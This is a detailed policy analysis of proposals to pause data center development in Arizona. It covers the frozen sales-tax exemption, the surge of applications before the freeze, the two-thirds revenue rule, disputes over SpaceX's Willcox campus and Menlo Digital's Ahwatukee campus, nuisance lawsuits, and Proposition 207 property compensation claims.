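A limit on pumping would protect a rural basin from a large new user better than any of these measures would. The election could make such a limit easier to pass. Myskow (2026), in *Energy and Water Issues Propel Democrats to Victory in Arizona*, thought Democratic control created an opportunity to reform the state's groundwater laws. A pumping limit would also cover farms and factories, which should satisfy Heywood.

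A moratorium would be most useful for saving water if these rules took a long time to write, because a cooling system is much easier to change before a data center is built than after. Lawmakers could get this benefit without a statewide halt by stopping only data centers that plan to use evaporative cooling or to pump from poorly regulated basins, and letting an air-cooled project in Phoenix go ahead.

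## Jobs, tax revenue and the frozen tax break

Data centers bring Arizona construction work and tax revenue, and a moratorium would postpone some of both. But since 2013 the state has let them buy equipment without paying sales tax, an exemption that cost it $55.9 million in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026. The three-year freeze on new exemptions may save much less than Democrats expected, because developers rushed to apply before it began.

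### What the exemption covers

An approved data center pays no state, county or city sales tax on its servers, software, cooling systems, generators, batteries or security equipment. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Computer data center tax relief; definitions*, the exemption also covers replacements and upgrades. Companies that rent a large enough share of the building also get the exemption.

To qualify, a project needs at least $50 million of investment within five years in Maricopa or Pima County, which include Phoenix and Tucson, or $25 million elsewhere. Land and buildings count toward the total. These amounts are low for today's projects; $50 million is less than 2% of the cost of Project Blue. The company does not have to create any jobs.

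The exemption normally lasts ten full calendar years after the year the approval takes effect, but it lasts twenty for a "sustainable redevelopment project". That category includes newly built data centers that cost at least $200 million and earn a green-building certificate, so many of the largest new projects could qualify.

The extra years are valuable because data centers keep buying equipment. A fiscal note on an earlier Arizona bill, *SB 1366*, used an estimate by the real estate firm Jones Lang LaSalle that data centers replace 60% of their initial equipment investment every three years. At that rate, a data center that opened with $1 billion of equipment would buy another $1.8 billion worth over the next nine years.

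The exemption cost very little for most of its existence. The table combines Department of Revenue figures from ABC15's *Price tag for Arizona's data center tax breaks jumps 15,000% since 2017* and Axios. The amounts for 2023 and 2024 are approximate, calculated backward from the growth rates that Alaina Mencinger of *The Arizona Republic* gave KJZZ.

| Fiscal year | Forgone revenue |
|---|---|
| 2017 | $359,585 |
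| 2020 | $1.4 million |
| 2023 | About $6 million |
| 2024 | About $19 million |
| 2025 | $38.5 million |
| 2026 | $55.9 million |

The 15,000% increase in ABC15's headline is correct, but it is measured from a tiny starting figure, so the ninefold rise since 2023 is more informative. In January the Grand Canyon Institute, a local think tank, expected the cost to reach at least $60 million by fiscal year 2027, a forecast that now looks low.

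National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) objects to calling this a loss. The group argues that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax, so exempting servers is ordinary tax treatment. Arizona's program fits that description poorly, because a company has to invest tens of millions of dollars and obtain a certificate to qualify, while a small business that buys the same servers for its own office gets nothing from the program. The group's argument would support exempting computers bought by any business.

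### How a repeal became a freeze

Republicans resisted the repeal that Hobbs proposed in January, and in May they passed a budget without Democratic support, according to Gila River Indian News' *Democrats Secure Historic 3-Year Freeze on Data Center Tax Giveaways*. The two sides announced a compromise on 9 June, AZFamily's *Arizona budget deal includes 3-year pause on data center tax exemptions* (2026) reported. Senator John Kavanagh said Republicans objected to repeal because the state had already promised the exemption to many data centers. "So had we canceled them, we'd be in court," he told Arizona Globe.

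The freeze stops the Arizona Commerce Authority, the state's economic development agency, from accepting applications for the tax break between 1 July 2026 and 30 June 2029. After that, the authority can take applications again until the program closes at the end of 2033. Cavero warned in June that without new standards, the industry would "simply wait out the moratorium" and return under the same rules.

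The $57 million saving is an estimate by the legislature's budget staff. The Joint Legislative Budget Committee's *House and Senate Budget Bills As Engrossed* estimates that the freeze would bring in $12 million in its first year, $19 million in its second and $26 million in its third. The first-year amount is only about a fifth of what the exemption cost in 2026, because data centers that already have the exemption keep it.

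These are small sums in a state budget. The same plan cut revenue by $281 million in the first year, mainly by adopting most of the new federal tax cuts, and gave $44.8 million in one-time money to childcare alone. The freeze would pay for only a small part of the programs Hobbs linked to it. David Livingston, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, told ABC15 he didn't think the freeze was a significant policy change, which is a reasonable view of its effect on the budget.

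The estimate was also uncertain from the start. In 23 months, Texas raised its forecast of its own exemption's cost for a single year from $130 million to $1 billion, according to Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate subsidies.

### The rush to apply

Developers filed 113 applications in the 17 days between the signing of the budget and the start of the freeze. Mencinger said no earlier year had more than 11. The Commerce Authority approved 107 and denied three, and applicants withdrew the other three, according to ABC15's *107 data center projects approved for tax breaks despite three-year moratorium*.

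Arizona received 113 applications in two weeks, 36% more than the 83 that the authority had approved in the previous 13 years, but slightly fewer than the 123 it had received in that time. Republican Senator Jake Hoffman incorrectly told *The Arizona Republic* that the state had received "136% more" applications in those two weeks than in the previous 13 years combined. His broader criticism, that the freeze had set off a flood of applications, was accurate.

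The program's definition of a data center lets an owner divide a single site into several data centers and get a certificate for each, provided each meets the investment minimum. This is one reason the 107 approvals do not mean 107 new data centers. Patrick Ptak of the Commerce Authority told ABC15 that many approvals may reflect several buildings planned on one parcel, expansions, or later phases of a project.

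Other certificates may never lead to construction. An applicant must state the expected investment and have an executive affirm that the project should meet the minimum, but does not need a tenant. The certificate also stays with the data center after a sale. A landowner who hopes to attract a developer therefore has good reason to apply.

Russell Smoldon, a lobbyist for the Data Center Coalition, speculated that close to half of the applications came from existing sites. He told Axios (*Two-week surge in data center tax break applications rivals 13-year total*, 2026) that the rest were largely from landowners without tenants or concrete plans, and he doubted that most would be built. Smoldon had an interest in making the rush look harmless. Mencinger got the impression from developers that a good number of the projects had some funding. One of these may be the $25 billion complex that Anita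 Verma-Lallian's company plans near Tonopah, west of Phoenix. She applied during the rush and told the Arizona Daily Star that most serious projects probably did too.

The approvals could cost the state money for a long time. An applicant can choose a start date up to five years after applying, so an approval from June 2026 could cover purchases until the end of 2041, or 2051 for a project that gets the twenty-year exemption.

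The rush may have eliminated much of the $57 million. If developers had kept filing at the old record of 11 applications a year, about 33 would have arrived during the three-year freeze. More than three times that many arrived before it started. But applications might have increased anyway because interest in the program was growing, and projects that never open cost the state nothing.

Hobbs's spokesman, Christian Slater, told Axios that nobody would decide to build a data center just because the deadline was near. That is probably true, but the freeze was meant to raise tax from projects developers were already planning. LUCHA, which campaigned for the repeal, still expected at least $57 million in savings, though Sundareshan's later doubt seems better founded.

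A moratorium with a start date announced in advance would encourage the same rush. It might be slower, because rezoning land usually requires public hearings, while the Commerce Authority has 60 days to decide on an application and a missed deadline counts as approval. But a bill could take months to pass, leaving time for a rush.

Lawmakers could reduce the rush by applying the halt to every project that lacked a permit on the day they introduced the bill. They made the tax-break freeze retroactive, but only to the beginning of July, so applications filed in June still counted. An earlier cutoff would cover more projects but give more developers a reason to sue.

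### Can the state stop projects that have tax approval?

Kavanagh said a moratorium would achieve little, citing the more than 100 data centers "in the pipeline." But a tax certificate exempts a project from sales tax without giving it permission to build. The developer still needs land-use approval from a city or county and a supply of electricity. A law that halted construction could stop a project without canceling its certificate.

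Data center plans can change a lot during local review. The developer of La Osa, a data center proposed near Eloy, cut its plan from 59 buildings to 11 after residents objected, according to ABC15's *Pinal County faces surge of data center and energy projects*. The project was rejected, and a tax certificate would not have prevented that.

Kavanagh's party distinguished between the two kinds of approval in June, when Arizona Senate Republicans' *Arizona becomes only state in the nation to deliver historic Trump tax* described the budget as stopping new tax certificates while letting construction continue.

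He is probably right about some of the projects. A developer that has permits and has started building may have a legal right to finish, but it is unclear from the 107 approvals how many developers are in that position.

A halt could also cause a developer to lose its tax exemption. If a project has not met the investment minimum after five years, the authority has to revoke its certificate, and a two-year halt would use up two of those years. Most large projects would still reach $50 million easily, because the price of the land counts toward the total. A bill could avoid the problem by extending the deadline by the length of the halt.

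### Jobs and tax revenue per project

Anthony Ramirez, an attorney who works with opponents of the Ahwatukee data center, asked in an interview with ABC15, "What are the taxpayers getting in return?" That is hard to answer because the exemption has no job requirement and the state keeps business information in the applications confidential. The Arizona Legislature's *taxation; omnibus; 2026-2027* (2026), part of the 2026 budget, now requires cities that want state money for roads and pipes serving a new factory to report how many jobs the factory should create and what they should pay. The same law froze the data center exemption but added no such requirement to it.

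Nevada publishes figures for individual projects. Its economic development office expected a data center near Reno to spend $58 million on equipment and create 11 jobs within five years, at an average of $36 an hour, according to Business Facilities' *Three Firms to Invest $71.1M In Nevada Operations* (2025). The data center would receive $5 million in tax breaks, or about $455,000 per job, and generate $9 million in new taxes over ten years. A plastics manufacturer approved at the same time expected to create 61 jobs and would receive $1.2 million in tax breaks, or about $20,000 per job.

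These forecasts come from an agency that tries to attract businesses, so they are more likely to be too high than too low. They still suggest that a data center does more for tax revenue than for permanent employment. But the Reno project is far smaller than Arizona's largest, and a campus costing billions may not have the same ratio of jobs to investment.

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, told ABC15 that data centers had added more than $13 billion to Arizona's economy and generated more than $1 billion in state and local taxes other than those the exemption waives. Sources count between 98 and 160 data centers, so the taxes would average roughly $6 million to $10 million each. ABC15 did not report how many years the tax total covers, so it can't be compared with the exemption's annual cost. The total also doesn't show how many of the data centers came because of the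 tax break.

The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts published better evidence on that question. Its *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) reports that the University of Georgia's Carl Vinson Institute of Government, in a study for the state, attributed 30% of Georgia's data centers to the state's tax exemption. The other 70% presumably would have come anyway, but they received the exemption too. The exemption cost Georgia $474.2 million in fiscal year 2025. If Arizona had the same percentages, about $39 million of its $55.9 million tax break last year would have gone to data centers that didn't need it.

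Arizona may differ from Georgia, but Verma-Lallian, speaking from the developer's side, similarly told the *Arizona Daily Star* that data centers cost so much to build that the tax break probably doesn't determine whether a deal goes ahead. Her account is persuasive because she wanted to keep the tax break.

Supporters of data centers often also count jobs outside the data centers themselves. Letters to the City of Phoenix cited a national report's estimate that each job in the industry supports more than six elsewhere. That estimate includes jobs with suppliers in other states, so the number for Arizona is probably lower.

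Evidence on construction jobs is weaker. The sheet metal workers' forecast for Project Blue covers only one trade and comes from a union that supported the project. Building a large data center clearly takes many more people than running it, so a halt would affect construction workers first.

### What a halt would delay or lose

A halt would postpone construction work and the permanent jobs and taxes from new projects, but it would not affect jobs at data centers that are already open. For a data center like the one near Reno, a two-year delay would postpone about $1.8 million in taxes. If the developer built in another state, Arizona would lose the full $9 million. If the halt applied only to new approvals, construction would decline more gradually.

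Developers who have already signed tenants would probably lose the most, because a company that needs computing power in 2027 may not wait until 2029 and might sign a long lease elsewhere. A landowner with a tax certificate but no tenant would lose less.

Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition told ABC15 that developers may turn to neighboring states such as Nevada if Arizona ends its tax break. A construction halt would be a stronger reason to leave. The Georgia study can't show how many would go, because even companies willing to come without a tax break couldn't build during a halt.

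Verma-Lallian worried that even the tax-break freeze would signal to the industry that Arizona did not welcome data centers. A moratorium would be a stronger signal. An end date fixed in law would probably limit the damage, since developers could keep their land and plan for that date.

### Why repeal may be harder than it looks

The two-thirds rule that Hobbs faced in January is in Article IX, section 22 of the state constitution. Nearly 72% of voters approved it in 1992, according to Ballotpedia's *Arizona Two-thirds For Taxes Amendment, Proposition 108 (1992)*. The Arizona Legislature's *Vote required to increase state revenues; application; exceptions* requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber for an act that produces "a net increase in state revenues", specifically including acts that reduce or eliminate a tax exemption.

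*Supermajority requirement for raising revenues jeopardizes Arizona's economic future*, from the Arizona Center for Economic Progress, says that the legislature has not reached a two-thirds vote for a tax increase since voters adopted the requirement. The center is a progressive think tank that opposes the rule.

The two-thirds rule applies only to acts that produce a net increase in state revenue, so a bill can end a tax break without a two-thirds vote if it cuts other taxes by at least as much. The 2026 tax law froze the data center exemption and abolished several tax credits, including one worth $3,000 a year for each new job, but its tax cuts were much larger, so state revenue fell overall. The constitution also requires an act covered by the rule to include a provision describing the vote it needs, and the closing sections of the Senate's version had no such provision.

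Democrats could probably use the same approach to repeal the exemption with a simple majority by cutting other taxes by at least as much in the same bill. But then the repeal would leave no additional money for childcare or water projects.

They could also try to restore only city and county sales taxes on data center equipment. The two-thirds rule does not apply to taxes that local governments impose, so a simple majority might be enough. The revenue would go to local governments instead of the state.

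Replacing the exemption with another charge would not avoid the two-thirds rule. Virginia's exemption cost $1.9 billion last year, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January*. After a long dispute, the state kept the exemption and introduced a temporary tax on electricity use, capped at $600 million a year, National Law Review reported. A similar state tax in Arizona would need a two-thirds vote if it raised net revenue, as would Hobbs's penny-a-gallon water fee unless lawmakers offset it with cuts elsewhere.

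Even with enough votes, lawmakers would have to decide whether to repeal the exemption for data centers that already have it. Repealing it only for future applicants would be legally safer but would raise no extra money before July 2029, when the freeze ends. To raise money sooner, the state would have to take the exemption away from some of the data centers (up to 190) it has approved since 2013. Kavanagh expected lawsuits if it did, and Mencinger also reported that the state could face liability.

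It is less clear that the companies would win. They could argue that they invested because the state promised them ten or twenty years of the tax exemption, and that the law lists only two reasons to revoke a certificate: failing to invest enough, and generating or selling electricity for use elsewhere. The state could answer that the exemption is a policy that lawmakers can change, not a contract.

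Companies that applied in June might have a weaker case than those that applied earlier. Many have probably spent little so far, and they applied knowing that the state was about to close the program. Under the freeze, "no new computer data centers qualify" for the exemption until mid-2029, and the state might also argue that this covers applications it was still reviewing on 1 July. The Commerce Authority evidently did not read it that way. The accounting firm KPMG, in its *This Week in State Tax (TWIST)* (2026), also understood that applications submitted by 30 June would be considered under the old rules.

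## Two disputed projects and the attorney general's own powers

Mayes's two main examples of why Arizona needs a moratorium are SpaceX's planned complex near Willcox and a campus that the developer Menlo Digital is building in Ahwatukee, in southern Phoenix. SpaceX still needs nearly all of its permits, so a law passed in 2027 could stop it. Menlo Digital expects to finish its data hall early in 2027, which may be too soon for a new law to affect it. Mayes could also sue either company under public nuisance law, but she has not yet won a ruling that would show how far that law reaches.

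### SpaceX's plan for Willcox

SpaceX applied to Cochise County on 30 October for a special use permit covering 747 acres beside the Willcox Playa, a dry lakebed where tens of thousands of sandhill cranes spend the winter. The application came from a subsidiary, Tombstone Resources, and did not mention SpaceX. Rules the county adopted this spring require such a permit for every data center, according to Cochise County's *Zoning Text Amendment Public Hearing* (2026). The company wants to build up to nine computing buildings in four stages. The project would need 1,500 megawatts at first and 6,000 at full size.

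At full size, the campus would draw about two-thirds as much power as all of Arizona Public Service's customers did at this year's peak. The Arizona Daily Star's *SpaceX proposes massive data center in southern Arizona* put its demand at about 2.5 times that of every data center in Maricopa County combined. Mayes says it would equal nearly 20% of the state's generating capacity, the most that all of Arizona's power plants could produce at once, Tony Davis reported in the *Star*. Solar farms and many other plants run well below capacity much of the time, so a data center running around the clock would use a larger share of the electricity the state's plants actually produce. But SpaceX plans to buy power from across the West, so the 20% indicates the project's size rather than how much power other Arizonans would lose.

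Some reports mistakenly gave the demand as six gigawatts "annually". A gigawatt is already a rate of energy use, so "annually" doesn't apply. A data center that drew six gigawatts all year would use about 53,000 gigawatt-hours.

### What Mayes asked and how SpaceX answered

In her letter of 19 November, Mayes asked the county's planning and zoning commission to wait until state and federal agencies had reviewed the project. Sheila McCorkle, a SpaceX vice president, wrote to the commission on 24 November that waiting would only delay those reviews. The Arizona Daily Star compared the two letters point by point.

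Mayes doubted that enough power could reach the site. The Apache Generating Station next door has a capacity of 625 megawatts, less than half of what SpaceX needs at first. She wrote that one of the region's two newest transmission lines was too small for the data center and that the other had no capacity left. McCorkle answered that the campus would not depend on Apache, because the station's owner, Arizona Electric Power Cooperative, would buy power from across the western grid. A local cooperative, Sulphur Springs Valley Electric, would deliver it. SpaceX would spend about $3.6 billion on the grid, beginning with new wires that would let existing lines carry two and a half times as much power.

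Patrick Ledger, who runs Arizona Electric Power Cooperative, told the *Star* that the first stage would not need new power lines but the project eventually would. If he is right, SpaceX has a plausible way to get the first 1,500 megawatts to the site, and Mayes's doubts about transmission apply mostly to the remaining 4,500.

The source of the electricity is less clear. McCorkle described plentiful solar and wind power in the region, some of which is wasted because the lines are congested, but she did not say how much of the campus's power would be renewable. SpaceX's batteries could run the full campus for about four hours, so stored solar power would not last the night and the campus would also need wind, gas or some other source. Mayes feared that this would lead to a new gas plant. SpaceX replied that it was not asking to build one and that its only gas generators would be backups, about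 10 megawatts for each building.

SpaceX has offered to pay for the grid upgrades in advance and post financial security before it receives power. McCorkle wrote that this would protect existing customers even if SpaceX never built the campus. But the offer would mainly protect customers of the two cooperatives, and would not cover any rise in the wholesale prices that other utilities pay.

SpaceX also advertised that household rates at Sulphur Springs could fall by up to 40%. *SpaceX asks Cochise County to keep its Dec. 9 data center hearing* (De Leon, 2026) reports that the application gave a range of 10% to 40%. The cooperative had written that the benefits "are not guaranteed", because they depend on state approval and on agreements it is still negotiating.

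The two sides disagreed partly because they were counting different uses of water. With dry cooling, SpaceX expects to use 7 to 10 acre-feet a year, mostly for drinking and restrooms, which is about as much as 20 to 30 homes use. It would also need 3 to 6 million gallons once to fill the cooling loops, and would use treated wastewater or truck the water in. Mayes pointed out that these figures leave out the water used to generate electricity. She estimated that generating one gigawatt of continuous power takes 3.6 to 6.8 million gallons a day. For six gigawatts, that would be 24,000 to 46,000 acre-feet a year, two to five times what Ceres estimates all Phoenix-area data centers and their power supply use today.

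McCorkle replied that the estimate had no bearing on the campus because SpaceX was not planning a gas plant. That answers the concern about wells near Willcox, since distant power plants would not pump from that basin, but not the concern about water use across the West, because some of those plants use water too. The total would be far below Mayes's estimate if most of the power came from solar and wind, but no one can calculate it unless SpaceX discloses what share they would supply.

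SpaceX estimates that the project would employ about 5,500 construction workers at its peak and 1,000 people permanently, including on-site contractors. The investment works out to about $50 million per permanent job. The company also promised the county a one-time sales tax benefit of $250 million and told residents that property taxes could fall by 20%.

### The county's conditions

On 2 December, county staff recommended that the commission approve the project with 13 conditions (De Leon, 2026, *County planners recommend approving SpaceX's Cochise data center, with 13 conditions*). The conditions would bar SpaceX from drilling new wells anywhere in the Willcox basin to serve the data center and from using groundwater for cooling. Before each stage, both cooperatives would have to report how much power was available, and SpaceX could not connect that stage until they confirmed it. The county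 would rely on the cooperatives, which want to sell SpaceX the power, to assess the grid, although the Corporation Commission would still have to approve their contract with SpaceX.

Mayes had asked for more: she wanted the commission to wait or, if it would not, to let the permit take effect only after SpaceX had every state and federal approval.

The staff would also let SpaceX exceed the county's usual limits on building height and land coverage and build around the clock. They concluded that nobody could fully prevent dust and noise from a project this big. They counted more than 1,000 public comments and described the response as "overwhelmingly opposed", yet they listed public input among the criteria the project met. That is hard to understand unless the criterion is whether the public had a chance to comment.

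The area's three state legislators support the project. The City of Willcox does not oppose it, but wants SpaceX to offset twice the water it uses by paying nearby farms to pump less. By SpaceX's own estimate, the farms would have to save at most 20 acre-feet a year, which is a small request for a $50 billion project.

### The supervisors' letter and the town hall

The supervisors voted 3–0 on 1 December to tell Mayes that her request deserved no more weight than a letter from a private citizen outside the county. De Leon (2026) reported in *Cochise supervisors vote 3-0 to tell Mayes her SpaceX data center letter* that they also asked her six questions, including whether she wanted the delay so that a statewide pause could take effect first. That question was fair because a delay of even two months would have moved the vote into the legislative session. Her spokesman told KJZZ that too many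 questions about the project remained unanswered, but he did not address the supervisors' question about the statewide pause.

Two days later Mayes held her town hall in a school gym a few miles from the site. KJZZ's *Dozens pack into Cochise County town hall event* (2026) put the crowd at more than 200, while Mendoza's *Cochise County residents voice opposition to proposed SpaceX data center* (2026) put it at nearly 300. More than 40 people spoke, most of them against the project. Mia Stowe, who lives less than two miles from the site, wanted assurances that someone would deal with any harm to residents' health and property. Melissa DiPesa, who grew up in the area, saw the project as an opportunity for rural children who would otherwise have to find work in Tucson. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *AG Kris Mayes demands written promises from SpaceX over Willcox data*, one resident was skeptical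 of the dry cooling because SpaceX had said at an earlier meeting that it was still developing the technology.

Besides promising to help draft a moratorium bill, Mayes demanded that SpaceX put its commitments in an enforceable document. "You better get it in writing," she said, according to *Tucson Daily Brief*. She cited Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis run by one of Musk's companies. She said the company had promised to use power from the local utility and then installed refurbished jet engines because it did not want to wait. SpaceX told the *Brief* that the Willcox site would have no gas turbines.

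SpaceX and Mayes are closer on this than the town hall suggested. McCorkle had already written that SpaceX supported making its water commitments enforceable, and the staff's conditions would do that if the commission adopts them. But the conditions De Leon described would not guarantee the jobs or the lower electric bills.

One resident asked Mayes to seek a court order to stop the vote, and she did not say whether she would. The commission had not voted as of 6 December, and its hearing was still set for 2 p.m. on 9 December. Its decision will be final unless someone appeals to the supervisors.

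### What a 2027 law could still stop in Willcox

If the commission approves the permit, SpaceX will have permission to use the land before the legislature meets. It will still need other approvals, according to McCorkle and the supervisors' chairman, Frank Antenori.

| What SpaceX would still need | Who decides |
|---|---|
| A contract on roads, emergency services and other local costs | County supervisors and SpaceX |
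| An electric service agreement | Corporation Commission |
| Permission to clear the land | County |
| An entrance from the highway | Arizona Department of Transportation |
| Dust and stormwater approvals | Arizona Department of Environmental Quality |
| Building permits | County |

A moratorium on zoning decisions alone would come too late to stop SpaceX's project, but one that also covered building permits or electric service agreements could stop it before construction begins. Antenori expects the remaining steps to take months. Ramanjulu reports in *Cochise County supervisors send letter to AG over SpaceX data center proposal* that Supervisor Kathleen Gomez said the project could be denied at any point. She was arguing against delaying the county's vote, but her point also suggests that legislators would have time to act.

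The Corporation Commission could block the project without a new law. In August it set up a process to review contracts between rural cooperatives and very large customers. Its staff will check whether a contract serves the public interest, whether the rates are reasonable and whether other customers would subsidize the new one, according to the commission's *ACC approves measure to ensure electric cooperative customers don't pay* (2026). Pratte and Hill, the incoming Democratic commissioners, attended the town hall, but they would need a Republican vote to reject the SpaceX contract.

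A moratorium could also take effect after the first stage and stop the other three, if lawmakers treated each stage as a new project. They would also have to decide how to treat expansions. SpaceX owns or is buying about 1,351 acres, and under the proposed conditions county staff could add land to the project without another commission vote, as long as the change did not make things noticeably worse for neighbors.

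### Menlo Digital's campus in Ahwatukee

Menlo Digital is building five data centers on 38 acres of an office park that borders three neighborhoods, according to KJZZ's *Attorney plans to sue Phoenix over a controversial data center project* (2026). The data centers would have a million square feet of space and use up to 257 megawatts, about 4% of the power SpaceX wants. The site's zoning has allowed offices and light industry since 1996. Phoenix's 2025 rules for data centers require a special permit that addresses health and safety, but the city does not apply them to Menlo's project because it gave the project preliminary approval in 2024.

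ABC15's *Ahwatukee neighbors calling for stronger regulations on data center under construction* reported that the company was halfway through permitting and expected to finish its substation by the end of 2026. In July the city council removed drainage and waterline easements from the property, a step toward allowing construction. Salt River Project said the developer would pay the full upfront cost of the infrastructure and that other customers' rates would not rise because of it, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Ahwatukee residents push back on proposed 38-acre Menlo Digital data center*.

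Neighbors complain about construction noise and floodlights, sometimes in the middle of the night. At a town hall that Mayes held in Mesa on 14 October, Ana Marshall said the city had told her it had not reviewed any of her complaints since April. Residents also worry about diesel exhaust from the backup generators. Kathy Monk, who lives half a mile away, told Mayes that her doctor had advised her to move because people that close would develop heart and lung problems. A court would need much better evidence than her account of a doctor's advice. Residents' concern about heat has more support, since Menlo plans to use air cooling and researchers at Arizona State University have measured warmer air near air-cooled data centers.

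The Ahwatukee Community Alliance, a neighborhood group, began legal action against the city in November, when its attorney, Anthony Ramirez, filed a notice of claim. The notice is required before a lawsuit and gives the city 60 days to respond. The alliance seeks $1 million for lost property value and $10 million for nuisance conditions, according to ABC15's *Neighborhood group prepares to sue City of Phoenix over data center*. It also questions whether Menlo's preliminary approval expired. If it did, the company might have to apply under the 2025 rules, which could help the neighbors more than the money would. Ramirez wants the city to hold a new zoning hearing and may ask a court to halt the project.

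A moratorium would probably help them less. Menlo could finish its data hall before a bill passes, and a halt to new approvals would affect only the permits it still lacked. A halt to construction could leave residents living beside an unfinished campus for as long as the moratorium lasted. The case for updating zoning rules before developers apply is much stronger here, but Phoenix has already updated its rules.

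### Public nuisance law

Mayes's office is investigating the Menlo project, and she told residents in October that she was considering a nuisance lawsuit. Under the legal test quoted in Arizona Capitol Times' *Mayes uses ‘public nuisance’ law to target proposed Surprise ICE facility* (2026), she would have to prove that the activity harms health, is indecent, offends the senses or obstructs the free use of property. She would also have to prove that it interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property for a whole neighborhood or a considerable number of people.

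Her most important case is against Fondomonte Arizona, a Saudi-owned alfalfa farm in La Paz County. She sued in December 2024, alleging that its pumping had dried up wells and caused land to sink. Groundwater pumping was largely unregulated there, so she argues that an activity can be a nuisance even if no other rule forbids it. In January 2026 the state water department began the process of regulating the basin, and Fondomonte asked the court to pause the lawsuit. Judge Scott Minder refused, reasoning that the department could not order the company to reduce existing pumping or compensate its neighbors, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *AZ attorney general's suit vs. Saudi alfalfa grower stays 'on track'*.

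That ruling let the case proceed but did not decide whether the pumping is a nuisance. Fondomonte can also rely on a state law that presumes good farming practices are reasonable, a defense that a data center would not have.

Mayes got a more concrete result from Riverview, a dairy that pumps groundwater near Willcox. In January 2026, Riverview agreed to an $11 million settlement that pays to replace neighbors' dry wells and to supply the neighbors with water in the meantime. The dairy will also stop irrigating 2,000 acres over 12 years. Because Riverview settled before Mayes sued, no judge ruled on her legal theory.

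Mayes has also used nuisance law against projects that had not been built. She sued two companies that planned a mine near homes, then dropped the case after a neighbor bought the land. In Benson, also in Cochise County, she threatened to sue Aluminum Dynamics over a planned recycling plant. The company abandoned the plan, and Mayes said it was now building in Mississippi, according to KJZZ's *Mayes says she'll explore nuisance law* (2026). The threat may not have been the only reason, since her office was also investigating whether Benson's planning commission had broken the state's open meeting law when it approved the plant, as KGUN 9's *Attorney General opens open meeting investigation* reported.

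The law lets the attorney general sue to prevent a nuisance, so she could try to stop a data center before it opens. But she would have to persuade a judge that the project was likely to cause serious harm, even though the developer might still change the plan. SpaceX's promises of dry cooling and no new wells would make a case about groundwater especially difficult. She would have more evidence against Menlo, because neighbors can already document the noise and lights. But a judge could address both by limiting working hours and still let the campus open.

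Mayes has also mentioned antitrust law, which deals with companies that collude or abuse monopoly power. It would not let her stop a data center for using too much water or electricity.

Critics think Mayes relies on nuisance law for problems it was not designed to solve. Clark (2026), in *Courts are no substitute for water-pumping markets*, argued that lawsuits over groundwater take years, turn on the facts of each case and leave other water users unsure what they may do. He would prefer that the state create tradable pumping rights. In a draft of the supervisors' letter, Antenori accused Mayes of wrongly believing she had "ultimate authority" to second-guess expert agencies, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Cochise County supervisor blasts AG Mayes over SpaceX concerns*. The supervisors have also cleared the way for a lawsuit to obtain records from her office, in a dispute that began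 after Aluminum Dynamics left Benson.

The criticism is most convincing when a company gives in to a threat, because nobody then learns whether Mayes would have won, and the next developer has no ruling to follow. But Clark's objection is also a reason for the legislature to act. If a statute set out where data centers can go and how much noise they can make, every developer would know the rules in advance, and Mayes would have less reason to threaten them one at a time.

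## Property rights and the cost of saying no

A statewide moratorium could leave Arizona owing landowners a lot of money. Under Proposition 207, which voters approved in 2006, the state or a local government must compensate a property owner if it passes a land use law that lowers the property's value. The government can avoid paying by exempting the owner, but each exemption could let another data center go ahead. A spokesperson for Mayes told the Arizona Daily Star in November that her office was still "analyzing" the legal issues.

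### Who can claim, and how much

The Arizona Legislature's *12-1134. Diminution in value; just compensation* is the core of the law. It gives a landowner a claim for compensation if a law enacted after the owner acquired the land reduces an existing right to use, divide, sell or possess it, and so lowers its market value. The government that enacted the law has to pay, which for a statewide moratorium would be the state.

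Under the Arizona Legislature's *12-1136. Definitions*, only the holder of the title counts as an owner. A developer with an option to buy the land or a company that planned to rent the finished building can't claim compensation. The loss is the drop in the land's market value on the day the law was enacted. Profits matter only as far as they affect what a buyer would pay for the land, so SpaceX could not demand anything close to the $50 billion it plans to spend near Willcox.

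Suppose someone bought 80 acres of industrial land in 2021 for $10 million. A data center developer would now pay $60 million for it, and a warehouse company would pay $20 million. If a new law permanently banned data centers there, the owner could demand $40 million in compensation, even though the land would still be worth twice what it cost. Anyone who bought the land after the ban would have no claim.

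The owner first sends the government a written demand for a specific amount. The government has 90 days to agree on a payment, change or repeal the law, or grant a binding waiver that exempts the parcel. If it does none of these, the owner can sue. Owners don't have to apply for a permit first, and they have at least three years from the law's effective date to bring a claim. A waiver still applies after the owner sells the land.

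Suing carries little financial risk for owners. Under the Arizona Legislature's *12-1135. Attorney fees and costs*, they never have to pay the government's legal fees, and a court may order the government to pay theirs if they win.

Some laws are exempt, including those that protect public health and safety, such as fire codes, sanitation rules and pollution controls. The government has to prove that an exemption applies. Another exemption covers uses "commonly and historically recognized as a public nuisance". KJZZ reported that Mayes pointed to it at her October town hall in Mesa, after a teacher worried that the developer of the Ahwatukee data center might sue the community for lost property value. Data centers as a class are probably too new to fit that wording, even if a court finds that a particular one is a nuisance.

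The free-market Goldwater Institute helped draft Proposition 207, according to its *Foothills Amicus Brief* (2024). In another publication, the institute called the law a success, with "none of the chaos opponents predicted".

### The claims against Phoenix

Phoenix's zoning rules did not mention data centers before 2025. The city handled them through "informal interpretation", according to the City of Phoenix's *Staff Report* (2025). After the city began requiring special permits, 11 landowners demanded a total of nearly $753 million. AZBEX (2026), which covers construction in Arizona, listed claims ranging from $10 million to $155.4 million.

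These figures come from the owners, and no court has tested them. Paying $750 million would take about 10% of the city's current operating budget, according to the Arizona Daily Star. By mid-November, Phoenix had given waivers to four claimants, was in court with a fifth, and had not settled with the rest. The city has so far lost control over some sites because of the claims but has not paid any money.

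The waivers are narrower than a general permission to build. One that went before the council, for land owned by the Sheely family, covered only the "Special Permit Provisions for Data Centers", according to the City of Phoenix. The family had claimed $112.8 million. Aligned Data Centers claimed $75 million. ABC15's *Phoenix negotiates with developers after data center zoning rules trigger claims* reported that the company wanted to turn a vacant office park in Deer Valley into a data center campus.

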